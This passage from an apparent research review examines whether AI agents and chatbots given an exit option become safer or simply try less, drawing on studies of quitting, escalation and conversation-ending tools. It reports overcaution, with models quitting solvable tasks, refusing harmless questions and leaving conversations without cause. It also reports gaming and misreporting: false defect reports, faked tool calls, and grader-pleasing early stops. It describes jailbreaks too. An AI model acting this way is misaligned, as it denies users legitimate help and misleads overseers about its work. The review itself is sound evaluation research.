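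But a free second attempt makes false reports more attractive. Suppose an agent has a chance q of solving a sound task, and reviewers accept a fraction f of false reports. Attempting the task at once earns q on average. Reporting it first earns 1.1f + (1 − f)q, which is higher by

f(1.1 − q).

This is positive for every possible q, so an agent that maximizes its score would report every task before trying it. With f at 10%, deducting about 0.13 points for each rejected report would remove the advantage, even on tasks the agent could never solve. The proposal includes penalties for agents that file false reports too often, and this calculation suggests developers would need them from the start.

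Developers could also include tasks they are confident are sound, and penalize reports on them, along with tasks that contain a planted defect. An accurate report of a planted defect would earn the usual bonus, and if an agent passed such a task, reviewers would check whether it had exploited the defect. But a bonus for finding defects might also make agents better at cheating, since they would practice looking for exploits in every task. It is unknown whether they would keep reporting those exploits after training, when reports no longer earn a bonus.

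Gomez's experiment couldn't reveal some kinds of dishonest reporting, because each agent worked alone and gained nothing from a false report. Gomez cites 2026 work by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors. An agent could also fabricate its evidence. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts it reviewed from the July incident contained deliberately faked tool calls. So reviewers would have to run the demonstration themselves before rewarding a report.

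## Are agents that may quit more careful, or do they try less?

An agent may also stop when nothing is broken. It may be careful and stop before a risky action, or it may give up on a hard task that it might have been able to finish. Both raise the exit rate, so the exit rate alone can't distinguish them.

### Quitting when an action is risky

Bonagiri and colleagues tested 12 models on 144 simulated scenarios in which a user makes a harmless request but leaves out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. A language model simulates the tools and scores each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

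Each agent ran with each of three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, and the second added only that the agent could quit at any time. The third listed situations in which the agent must quit, such as when it needed more information to act safely, but prohibited quitting if the agent could get that information through safe actions. In the Bitcoin example, the agent with the second prompt noticed the ambiguity but sent the money to the first address anyway. With the third prompt, it stopped and asked.

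Just offering agents the option to quit raised safety by 0.17 points on average and lowered helpfulness by less than 0.01. Telling them when to quit raised safety by 0.39 points and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The 0.03 drop averages a 0.10-point loss among the six proprietary models, which quit more often, and a 0.04-point gain among the six open models.

The quit rates make it possible to separate replacement from spillover. Quitting can raise a run's safety score by at most 3 points, from 0 to 3, so if an agent quits a share *s* of its runs, replacement can add at most 3*s* to its average score. Any larger rise must come from spillover into other runs or from chance.

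| Model | Prompt | Runs that quit | Most that quitting can add | Actual rise in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Told when to quit | 72.4% | 2.17 | 1.21 |
| GPT-4o | Told when to quit | 57.9% | 1.74 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | Told when to quit | 12.4% | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Option only | 3.4% | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Option only | 2.1% | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Option only | 0.7% | 0.02 | 0.10 |

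Claude 4 Sonnet's quits are enough to explain its whole gain. If the runs it quit would otherwise have scored 1.02, its average without the option, and instead scored 2.7, quitting alone would add 0.724 × (2.7 − 1.02), or about 1.2 points, with no change in the other runs. If every quit had scored a perfect 3, the other runs would have averaged 0.2, so there is no sign that Claude became more careful in the runs it continued.

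Qwen 3 8B, by contrast, quit only five runs, so at least 0.23 of its 0.33-point safety gain came from something other than quitting. The prompt may have made it more cautious in general. It may also have stopped to ask a question without announcing that it was quitting, which the quit rate might not count. Its helpfulness rose slightly, by 0.04, so it doesn't seem to have become safer by doing less.

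The other explanation is chance, which is hard to rule out because the study reports no error bars or repeated runs. If the score on a typical scenario moved up or down by one point at random between runs, the average over 144 scenarios would typically move by 1/√144, or about 0.08 points. Chance could therefore account for the 0.08 points that quitting doesn't explain for Llama 3.3 70B. The unexplained 0.23 points for Qwen 3 8B is almost three times as large, but it is also the most extreme result among 12 models, so a repeat would probably find a smaller difference.

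In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026), who also worked on the quitting study, ran two compressed copies of the same model on these scenarios. Their safety scores differed by 0.04 to 0.06, which provides another rough yardstick.

With the second prompt, GPT-4o mini quit 10.3% of its runs, but its safety score didn't rise and its helpfulness fell by 0.21. This suggests that the option to quit doesn't make agents more careful in general. As in Gomez's experiment, the larger gains with the third prompt may come from that prompt's instructions rather than the option to quit.

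### How the scoring treats a quit

The small loss of helpfulness depends on how the study defines helpfulness. An agent that stops to ask about a risky, ambiguous request scores 2 out of 3 for helpfulness, while one that completes the request dangerously can score 0. If the evaluator accepted every quit as justified, an agent that always quit would therefore average 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. No model in the study averaged more than 2.23 for safety or 1.98 for helpfulness. The scenarios are risky by design, so they are weak evidence of how often these agents would quit a routine task.

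Plaut later removed safety from the definition of helpfulness. A total refusal then typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. An agent that points out the missing detail and offers clear options scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. One that finds the detail with its tools and then acts safely scores 3 for both, so on this scale the most careful agent often doesn't need to quit.

However, training did not lead models to that strategy. Plaut trained four small open models on pairs of runs from these scenarios, some for safety, some for helpfulness and some for both. Across all versions, gains in safety came with roughly proportional losses in helpfulness, even though the training data included runs that scored well on both. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a patient's new dose of a diabetes drug before training. After training for safety, it asked the user for the dose, which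 was safer but left the task unfinished.

*AgentAbstain* uses act-or-abstain pairs to test whether an agent stops in the right places. Of the 17 models Liu and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting both halves of a pair right 59.5% of the time, and 13 scored below 50%. An agent that ignored the task and chose at random would score at most 25%. A model's skill at the tasks had little bearing on how well it abstained.

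Some agents in that test stopped too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then told the user that rebooking had failed. An evaluator who read only the final message might consider such an agent cautious, even though it left the user without a flight, so Liu and colleagues also checked which actions each agent had taken.

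### Effort after the task becomes hopeless

Chen and colleagues measured effort more directly, using software repairs blocked by obstacles such as a read-only source folder. They marked the step in each run when the agent had seen enough to know it needed outside help. Agents reached that point after 7.5 steps on average, with or without the escalation tool. They then made an average of 38.9 further tool calls without the tool and 17.5 with it. With the tool, the share of runs that used the full 80-step budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%.

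The agents therefore spent as long as before finding the obstacle, but less time on work that couldn't succeed. The share of runs with an unsafe request after the agent had found the obstacle, such as guessing an administrator's password or disabling a test, was 3.89% without the tool and 0.68% with it. In these runs, trying less and being more careful were largely the same thing, because the unsafe requests came after the legitimate approaches had failed.

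The tool may have led GPT-5.6 Terra to complete fewer repairs on temporary faults, which clear after a retry. It made nine of the ten premature handoffs described earlier, and its success rate on these faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, or 13 fewer successful runs out of 204. The premature handoffs explain at most nine of those 13.

Agents can escalate more often without trying less on ordinary tasks. Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the escalation tool, so Chen and colleagues added a program that pointed out the evidence the agent had already collected. The model then escalated 42.5% of blocked runs, up from 16.3%, while its success rate on tasks without an obstacle barely changed, from 50.3% to 49.0%.

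An option to stop can also lead an agent to stop regardless of the evidence. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant passages, then told them they could also answer from memory. Two small models hardly changed, but a third, Qwen3-8B, began to answer too early. On questions where the tool would return relevant passages after three failed searches, the model answered before seeing any of them 55% of the time.

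Without that permission, most agents searched for too long, even though they correctly judged 97% to 100% of a failing tool's results to be useless. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of those questions after the fifth. When Zhang and colleagues forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right. A rule that ended its search after five useless results prevented wasted effort and raised its overall success rate from 50.1% to 59.8%.

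### Steps saved and tasks lost

An exit can do more harm on tasks that are hard but solvable. In *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested exits in text-based worlds, where an agent might have to find a bowl in a simulated house and examine it under a lamp. In one version, they told the agent to write "EXIT" if the task seemed complete or more attempts seemed pointless. In another, they left out this instruction and had the same model check the record after every step and decide whether to end the run.

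The table gives the share of 134 household tasks completed and the average number of steps, with a limit of 40.

| Model | No exit | Exit offered in the prompt | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1%, 33.4 steps | 14.2%, 15.9 steps | 20.9%, 9.6 steps |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1%, 19.0 steps | 61.2%, 13.8 steps | 70.2%, 13.4 steps |
| Mistral 7B | 20.9%, 34.8 steps | 14.9%, 23.9 steps | 11.2%, 24.9 steps |
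| Mistral 24B | 58.2%, 25.9 steps | 31.3%, 17.4 steps | 57.5%, 20.5 steps |

Offering the exit in the prompt shortened every model's runs and reduced its success. Mistral 24B lost almost half its successes and also became less efficient, taking about 56 steps per completed task with the exit, compared with 45 without it.

Lu and colleagues also counted the steps an agent took in failed runs after its last sign of progress. For Llama 3.1 70B, these wasted steps fell from 2.3 to 1.4 per run, while total steps fell by 5.2. Most of the reduction therefore came from the part of the run when the agent was still making progress. For Llama 3.1 8B, which failed most tasks anyway, more than half of the steps saved were wasted steps.

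A separate check did less harm than an exit in the prompt for three of the four models on these tasks, and it almost eliminated Mistral 24B's losses. But it isn't reliably better. In a grid world where agents had to reach and move objects, the check cut Llama 3.1 8B's success rate from 41.1% to 16.1%, while the exit in the prompt left the rate unchanged. In strategy games, an exit in the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 70B's success rate only from 45.0% to 41.7%, a difference of two tasks out of 60.

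These losses don't prove that the agents became less willing to work. "EXIT" could mean either "finished" or "stuck", so some agents may have stopped because they wrongly believed they were done. The two larger models also had a stricter instruction, to end the task "without delay", which may be why they lost more tasks. The study didn't report success separately for runs in which the agent never exited, so the results don't show whether having the option to exit changed behavior in those runs.

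An early exit can still be worthwhile if another model continues the task. When a check ended Mistral 24B's run and Llama 3.1 70B used the remaining steps, the success rate rose by more than 10 points within the same 40-step limit. Only two tasks that Mistral would have finished alone failed after the switch. The gain depends on having a stronger model available, since Llama 3.1 70B completes 76.1% of these tasks by itself.

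Some agents almost never use an exit. In a small experiment of 400 runs, Gemma had a tool for ending its run. When it wasn't told how many steps it had left, it never called the tool, even at a dead end. When it was told, it called the tool in about 2% of runs, always on its last step, when stopping could no longer save any steps.

### The same question in opinion surveys

Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether a "no opinion" choice removes guesses or invites people to think less. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) tested both views in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, using nine experiments within three household surveys. People chose "no opinion" more often if they had less education, put little effort into answering, or reached the question late in the survey. Answers were just as consistent over time when the choice was left out, which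 suggests that many of the people who chose it had real opinions. The researchers concluded that the option may hide meaningful answers without improving the rest. This became the conventional view, but *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) notes that the evidence comes from interviews conducted around 1990 and calls for a reassessment. Leaving the choice out resembles the forced-answer test, but these results are about people and don't establish how a language model will behave.

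### Agents that stop early without an exit

A coding agent can always stop early by declaring the task finished. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes agents that reason about which tests the grader will probably run, write a few easy ones, and stop as soon as their code passes. In one example, which Fu takes from earlier work at DeepMind, an agent tests a function only on an empty list and then writes it to always return an empty list. A monitor looking for cheating may find nothing wrong, because the agent hasn't tampered with the grader or exploited a bug.

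Fu attributes this to training that makes models act on their guesses about what the grader rewards, and reports that it tends to be worse in larger models. Forcing the agent to keep working or giving it better training examples helps. Fu draws on experience training such agents but gives no rates, so we can't tell from this account how common the problem is.

Studies of exits need a baseline for unfinished work, because an agent that delivers incomplete solutions when it has an exit might have delivered the same ones without it. An exit could even help if it led an agent to report that it was stuck instead of declaring a half-finished task complete. Counting exits would make that agent look less diligent, although it had done the same work and described it more honestly.

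Agents often keep working long after they have found a correct solution. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved an agent's code after every step and later ran the official tests on each version, without showing the agent the results. In successful repairs by Claude Haiku 5.5, a median of 54% of the steps came after the code was already correct, compared with 36% for GPT-6 Luna. On one set of tasks, Laguna-XS.2, an open model, typically had a correct solution at step 38 but stopped at step 95.

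Agents spent about half to two-thirds of these extra steps on checks such as running tests. These checks may be useful, since an agent can't know whether its code will pass tests it hasn't seen. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct solution, depending on the model and the tasks, the agent kept working, broke the solution, and ultimately failed.

These results don't contradict Fu's, because Cim and colleagues measured the delay only in successful runs, while an agent that stops after an easy check often has a wrong solution. The results also show that the number of steps is a poor measure of effort. An exit that removed 20 steps would do no harm if the code was already correct, but could keep the agent from reaching a solution if it wasn't. Researchers can tell these cases apart by testing the saved versions, as Cim and colleagues did.

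### How sure an agent has to be

Models also differ widely in how readily they exit. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (*Act or Escalate?*, 2026) measured this by asking eight models to predict human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. They told each model how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases. After each prediction, they asked the model to choose between acting on it and escalating to a person. A model's implicit threshold is the stated accuracy at which it escalates half the time.

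GPT-5-mini had a threshold of 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano had one of 91%. If the prompt gave an accuracy of 80%, GPT-5-mini would usually act and GPT-5-nano would usually escalate. Qwen3.5-9B had a threshold of 56%, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B had one of 81%, so the larger model didn't always have the lower threshold. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted threshold was above 100%, so they would be expected to escalate more than half the time even if the rule were always right.

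If an error is four times as bad as escalating, then under Chow's rule an agent should act only when its chance of being right is at least 75%. By that standard, GPT-5-mini would act too often and GPT-5-nano would escalate too often, although both had the same exit.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also estimated each model's confidence from how often it escalated when they left the accuracy out. Models were overconfident in 66% of the comparisons, but confidence didn't predict the threshold. Mixtral 8x7B was overconfident and still escalated often. GPT-5-mini was slightly underconfident in most comparisons and still acted readily. GPT-5-mini's average confidence was close to its accuracy only because large errors cancelled out. Its confidence was up to 38 points too low for some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high for some toxic comment decisions.

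Telling the models that an error was four times as bad as escalating helped most when they were also allowed to reason. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the 75% threshold.

| Model | Neither | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on written examples showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made nearly every decision correctly, even on movie preferences, which weren't in the training examples.

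This corrected the model's threshold but not its estimate of its own accuracy. When the researchers removed the stated accuracy from the hotel and loan questions, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and applied the same arithmetic to it. Across cost ratios, about 84% of its decisions were still correct, because at extreme ratios almost any estimate leads to the same choice. At a ratio of 4, where the estimate matters most, only 48% to 68% were correct.

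## Does an exit option change what a model refuses or answers when the exit is not used?

A chatbot that can leave a conversation can do so instead of refusing a harmful request. The option could also change its behavior in conversations it never leaves. It might refuse less because it can still leave if the conversation gets worse, or refuse more because the option signals that trouble is likely. In the quitting study, Qwen 3 8B's safety score rose by more than its few exits could explain, which suggests such an effect, but the study didn't measure refusals separately.

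### How often models leave conversations

Ensign and colleagues tested three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 2B and GLM-4 32B) on real ChatGPT conversations. Each model wrote its own reply to every user message, with ChatGPT's earlier replies left in place. The model could leave by calling a tool, printing a string, or answering a question that the researchers inserted after each reply and deleted before the conversation continued. For all three methods, the researchers told the model in the prompt that its choice would not affect the current conversation.

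The models bailed in 0.28% to 32% of conversations, depending on the model and the method. These rates are probably too high, for two reasons. On a separate set of requests, models bailed up to four times as often after a reply by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 as after one of their own, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. About 22% of Qwen's bails in response to the inserted question were also mistakes. For instance, after a series of translation requests, the model might translate the question instead of answering it. Correcting for both problems lowers the estimate to between 0.06% and 7%.

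To compare more models, the researchers wrote BailBench, a set of 1,630 single-message requests in 163 categories. The median bail rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. These rates don't represent ordinary use, because the researchers built the set from situations where some model had bailed, and 1,460 of the requests involve harm.

### Leaving without refusing

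Models sometimes bail when they would not refuse, which is evidence that an exit is not just a firmer kind of refusal. Ensign and colleagues estimate that 0% to 13% of the real conversations contained a bail but no refusal. Models can also refuse without bailing. When asked to help cover up evidence of a bomb in a crowded building, one model refused but stayed in the conversation. The researchers' explanation is that it might talk the user out of it by staying.

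Several jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, made Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B refuse less often on BailBench, while bails without a refusal rose from 0–2% to as much as 34%. The researchers also tested copies of Qwen3-8B that other developers had edited to remove the internal activity that drives refusal. In these copies, bails without a refusal rose from 3% to as much as 31%, but only with some of the exit methods. With the inserted question, two of the three edited copies bailed less often.

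Part of this rise would occur even if the models bailed no more often than before. Suppose a model bails on 30% of requests and refuses 90%, and the two are unrelated. It then bails without refusing on 3% of requests. If a jailbreak cuts refusals to 10%, that share rises to 27% with no change in how often the model bails. The researchers report that jailbreaks tended to increase bailing too, but the extra bails may be reactions to the jailbreak rather than refusals in another form. A jailbreak adds strange and often hostile text to the conversation, and jailbreak attempts are one of the situations in which models bail.

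Across models, refusal rate on BailBench didn't seem to predict bail rate, but the statistical tests were inconclusive.

### The comparison that is missing

These results show that bailing and refusing are partly separate behaviors, but they don't show whether offering an exit changes how often a model refuses. When a model bails with the tool or the string, it may write nothing else, which leaves no reply to classify as a refusal or an answer. Ensign and colleagues therefore measured refusals in separate replies to the same requests, collected with no exit available. For each request, they multiplied the chance of not refusing by the chance of bailing.

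If a model refuses a request half the time and bails half the time, this method estimates that it bails without refusing 25% of the time. The true figure could be zero, if the model bails exactly when it would have refused, or 50%, if it bails exactly when it would have answered. The calculation also assumes that the exit doesn't change the refusal rate, so it can't be used to test for such a change. The inserted question can't be used for that either, because it is added after the reply and removed before the next one, so the model never sees it while deciding whether to refuse.

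A direct test would be to send a model the same requests with and without the exit and count refusals, answers and bails in each case. Suppose a model without an exit refuses 60 of 100 requests and answers 40. The table shows three hypothetical results after adding the exit.

| Bails | Refusals | Answers | What must have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 | 35 | Bails could have replaced 25 refusals and 5 answers, with no spillover |
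| 30 | 20 | 50 | The model now answers at least 10 requests it used to refuse |
| 5 | 75 | 20 | The model now refuses at least 15 requests it used to answer |

The middle row would worry a safety team most. Refusals and bails together fall from 60 to 50, so the exit has made the model more willing to help with harmful requests. Someone who counted only the 30 bails would think the model had become more cautious. A test would need to repeat each request many times, since a model may refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next.

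The test also needs a control for the presence of a tool, which is hard to design because a model can use even an unrelated tool as an exit. Ensign and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a tool that only produced a random word, expecting it to have no effect, but the model used it to avoid answering. In one case its reasoning described the tool as a way to "sidestep the issue without giving any unwanted details". The researchers don't report how often this happened.

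### Priming

A model reads the description of its exit before it reads the user's message. Ensign and colleagues list as a risk that this could prime the model to expect a stressful conversation and to trust the user less. They also suggest that a model might take the tool as a sign that it should leave, and steer the conversation toward a natural close. Neither effect would appear in the bail rate if the model never used the tool.

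The researchers also list the risk that a model which has come to expect an exit might report distress when it doesn't have one. In the four-cell comparison, this would appear in the copy trained with the exit but tested without it. They raise these risks as possibilities but don't test them, and they list the effect of an exit on unrelated tasks as an open question.

Changing an exit's wording mostly changed how often models bailed, rather than which kinds of request they bailed on. The researchers chose "switch to a new interaction" because they thought "end the conversation" might sound too drastic, but some models bailed more often with the stronger wording. Changing the method, for example from the tool to the inserted question, did change which requests models bailed on, so a result for one kind of exit may not hold for another.

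### An unused tool can suppress answers

Stronger evidence that an unused option matters comes from *When Tools Get in the Way*, a study of tools unrelated to leaving. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 easy questions on ten subjects and gave six models a tool related to each question's subject but useless for answering it. For example, a model with a tool for looking up current weather had to name the layer of the atmosphere that contains most weather. Each model answered the same questions with and without the tool, and the prompt neither encouraged nor discouraged using it.

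The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it. A model might have called the useless tool and then failed to answer, so the last column of the table takes each model's total drop in accuracy and subtracts the share of questions on which it called the tool. The result is the minimum drop that must have come from questions where the model didn't call the tool.

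| Model | Right, no tool | Right, tool available | Tool called | Smallest loss without a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 68.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 20.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 8.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 0 |

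At least part of the loss is spillover for the three Gemini models, and nearly all of it is for Flash-Lite. Without a tool, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, which measures wind speed, but with the weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Llama's loss could come entirely from pointless tool calls. GPT-OSS and Grok hardly changed, so the effect depends on the model. Greater ability doesn't reliably prevent it, since Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a third of its answers while the much smaller GPT-OSS lost almost none.

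Paturi and colleagues think that some models treat the tool's purpose as a limit on what they may answer. The results by subject fit this explanation, since losses were among the largest where the tool's function was closest to the question. For example, when the tool calculated definite integrals and the questions asked for indefinite ones, the median model got only 37% right. The median was 91% on measurement questions with a unit-conversion tool.

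To test whether seeing the tool used properly would help, the researchers placed a successful tool call earlier in the conversation and asked the same questions again. The models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost when the tool became available, but lost another 232 that they had previously kept. Llama rose from 38.0% to 65.2% and Flash-Lite from 23.4% to 39.0%. The two larger Gemini models fell by 2.4 and 3.4 points, which is small enough to be chance because each model answered each question only once per condition.

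Adding a short instruction restored much of the lost accuracy. It said that tools are optional, that having one doesn't limit the questions the models may answer, and that they should answer from their own knowledge when the tool doesn't fit. With this instruction, Llama got 83.6% right, Gemini 2.5 Flash 93.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 93.4%. Flash-Lite reached only 64.4%, still 35 points below its score without a tool.

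The instruction had mixed effects on questions that did need the tool. GPT-OSS called the tool on 72.4% of them instead of 94.4%, and its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. But Llama's rose from 35.0% to 87.2% and Flash-Lite's from 78.8% to 95.8%, so the instruction helped these two models both on questions that needed the tool and on questions that didn't.

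Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged whether answers were correct, belongs to the same family as three of the six models tested. This is a minor concern, because the questions have short, checkable answers and a bias toward its own family would have made the Gemini models' losses look smaller. The models' age is a bigger concern, because all six date from 2025 or earlier and newer models have had more training with tools.

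### Why a lookup tool is not an exit

An information tool is an imperfect stand-in for an exit. A weather tool suggests that the model's job is to report the weather, which could lead it to refuse other questions. An exit isn't tied to a topic, so it can't narrow the model's job in this way. It could instead suggest that the conversation may turn hostile or that giving up is acceptable, but this experiment doesn't test how models react to either suggestion.

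The lost answers also weren't refusals in the sense used here, because Flash-Lite's response to a harmless question was a claim that it couldn't answer, not an objection to the request. The effect on harmful requests could even be the opposite. Paturi and colleagues cite work by Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) in which adding tools made models violate policies more often under identical prompts.

A model can also still answer the question after a useless lookup, whereas a real exit ends the conversation. A model may therefore learn to ignore an exit until it is needed. The best evidence on a real exit suggests a small effect, at least for agents, since Chen and colleagues' escalation tool hardly changed success on ordinary software repairs. But those tasks were harmless, so they can't show whether the tool would change refusals.

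Two findings from the lookup experiment do apply to exits. A tool can change a model's answers without being used, and the size of the change in one model can't be predicted from its size in another. A developer who adds an exit would have to measure its effect on that model, using ordinary questions and harmful requests as well as the situations the exit is meant for.

### Claude's tool for ending conversations

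In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat products (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). Anthropic considers it highly uncertain whether AI models have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for them, and developed the feature mainly as a precaution in case they do. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks and showed apparent distress when users kept seeking harmful content. In simulations where it could end such conversations, it tended to do so.

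Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it have failed, or when the user asks. It is not supposed to do so if someone may be at imminent risk of harm. The user can't send more messages in an ended conversation, but can start a new one immediately or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The threshold seems to be high in practice. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter describes trying and failing to make Claude end a chat.

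Anthropic now uses the exit to help enforce its *Usage Policy*, which has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" since November 12, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*, the rule doesn't cover ordinary frustration or pushback, and the exit works both on Claude's chat site and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, describes ending the conversation as the main way of enforcing the rule.

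Claude can leave a conversation only as a last resort, after refusing or redirecting several times, so the exit can replace later refusals but not the first. If having the exit changes how often Claude refuses a first request, the change is therefore a spillover effect.

Spillover would also affect far more people than the exits do. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes Anthropic's figures for the emotional tone of that model's replies to users. The tone was negative in 3.8% of conversations. User abuse accounted for 4.4% of those and requests for illegal content for 1.5%, so together they made up about 0.2% of all conversations. The figures leave out abusive conversations in which Claude's tone stayed neutral, but they suggest that the situations the tool is meant for are rare. If the tool's presence changed Claude's refusals in 1% of all conversations, it would affect about five times as many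 conversations as that 0.2%.

The instructions for an exit tool could prime a model even when it doesn't use the tool. According to Ensign and colleagues, Claude Opus 4's instructions tell it not to leave conversations involving suicide, mental health crises or violence, and require it to warn the user before leaving. Placing these instructions before every conversation might make a model more alert to danger, although the emphasis on leaving only as a last resort could equally make it more patient.

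Anthropic's announcement gives no figures on refusals with and without the tool, so it doesn't show whether the tool affects them. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, reports that Anthropic also hasn't published how often Claude uses the tool. Anthropic could measure the effect on refusals fairly easily by replaying the same first messages with and without the tool's description.

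### Leaving for no good reason

Models also leave conversations when they should stay. This conversational form of over-abstention can do more damage than a single "I don't know" because it also prevents every later answer.

In the clearest case that Ensign and colleagues describe, Qwen2.5-7B made a mistake, the user corrected it accurately, and the model acknowledged the error and then ended the conversation. The reason it gave was that leaving would keep the user from relying on more wrong information. But a correction should make the next answer more likely to be right, because it gives the model information it lacked. Leaving at that point also penalizes users for pointing out errors. The stated reason may not be the real cause, because models' accounts of their own behavior are unreliable.

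Other unwarranted bails followed messages written in capital letters, a discussion of writer's block, and mentions of ordinary bodily functions that the model treated as disgusting. Hermes 3 3B, a small open model, bailed on almost every kind of request. On 59 neutral messages, it bailed 59% of the time when the inserted question listed leaving first and 11% when it listed staying first. A larger model from the same developer, trained on identical data, didn't behave this way. So some bails come from a model's quirks or the order of the choices and have little to do with the conversation.

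A forced-answer test for conversations would keep the model in the chat after it tries to leave and score what it writes next. The bail study ran a version of this by accident, because its tool did nothing. Qwen sometimes called the tool 5 to 15 times in a row before responding as requested. In one case, it said after 13 calls that it would write the story the user had asked for. The repeated calls therefore didn't show that Qwen was unable to do the task or would refuse if it had to stay.

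In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat could end conversations, and users complained that it did so too readily. Ensign and colleagues think this was because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial output. Microsoft reportedly instructed the model to end the conversation if there was any confrontation or tension with the user, which would include many justified complaints about wrong answers.

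Training a model on examples of leaving could make unwarranted exits more common, since models tuned to abstain can over-refuse. A strict rule such as Claude's reduces unwarranted exits, but Ensign and colleagues warn that it may also prevent some justified ones. They suggest making the exit less final. Auren, a companion app built on Claude, lets the model block a user for a limited time and extend the block if the behavior continues. Developers could also let the model skip a reply without closing the conversation and respond again once the user calms down or changes the subject.
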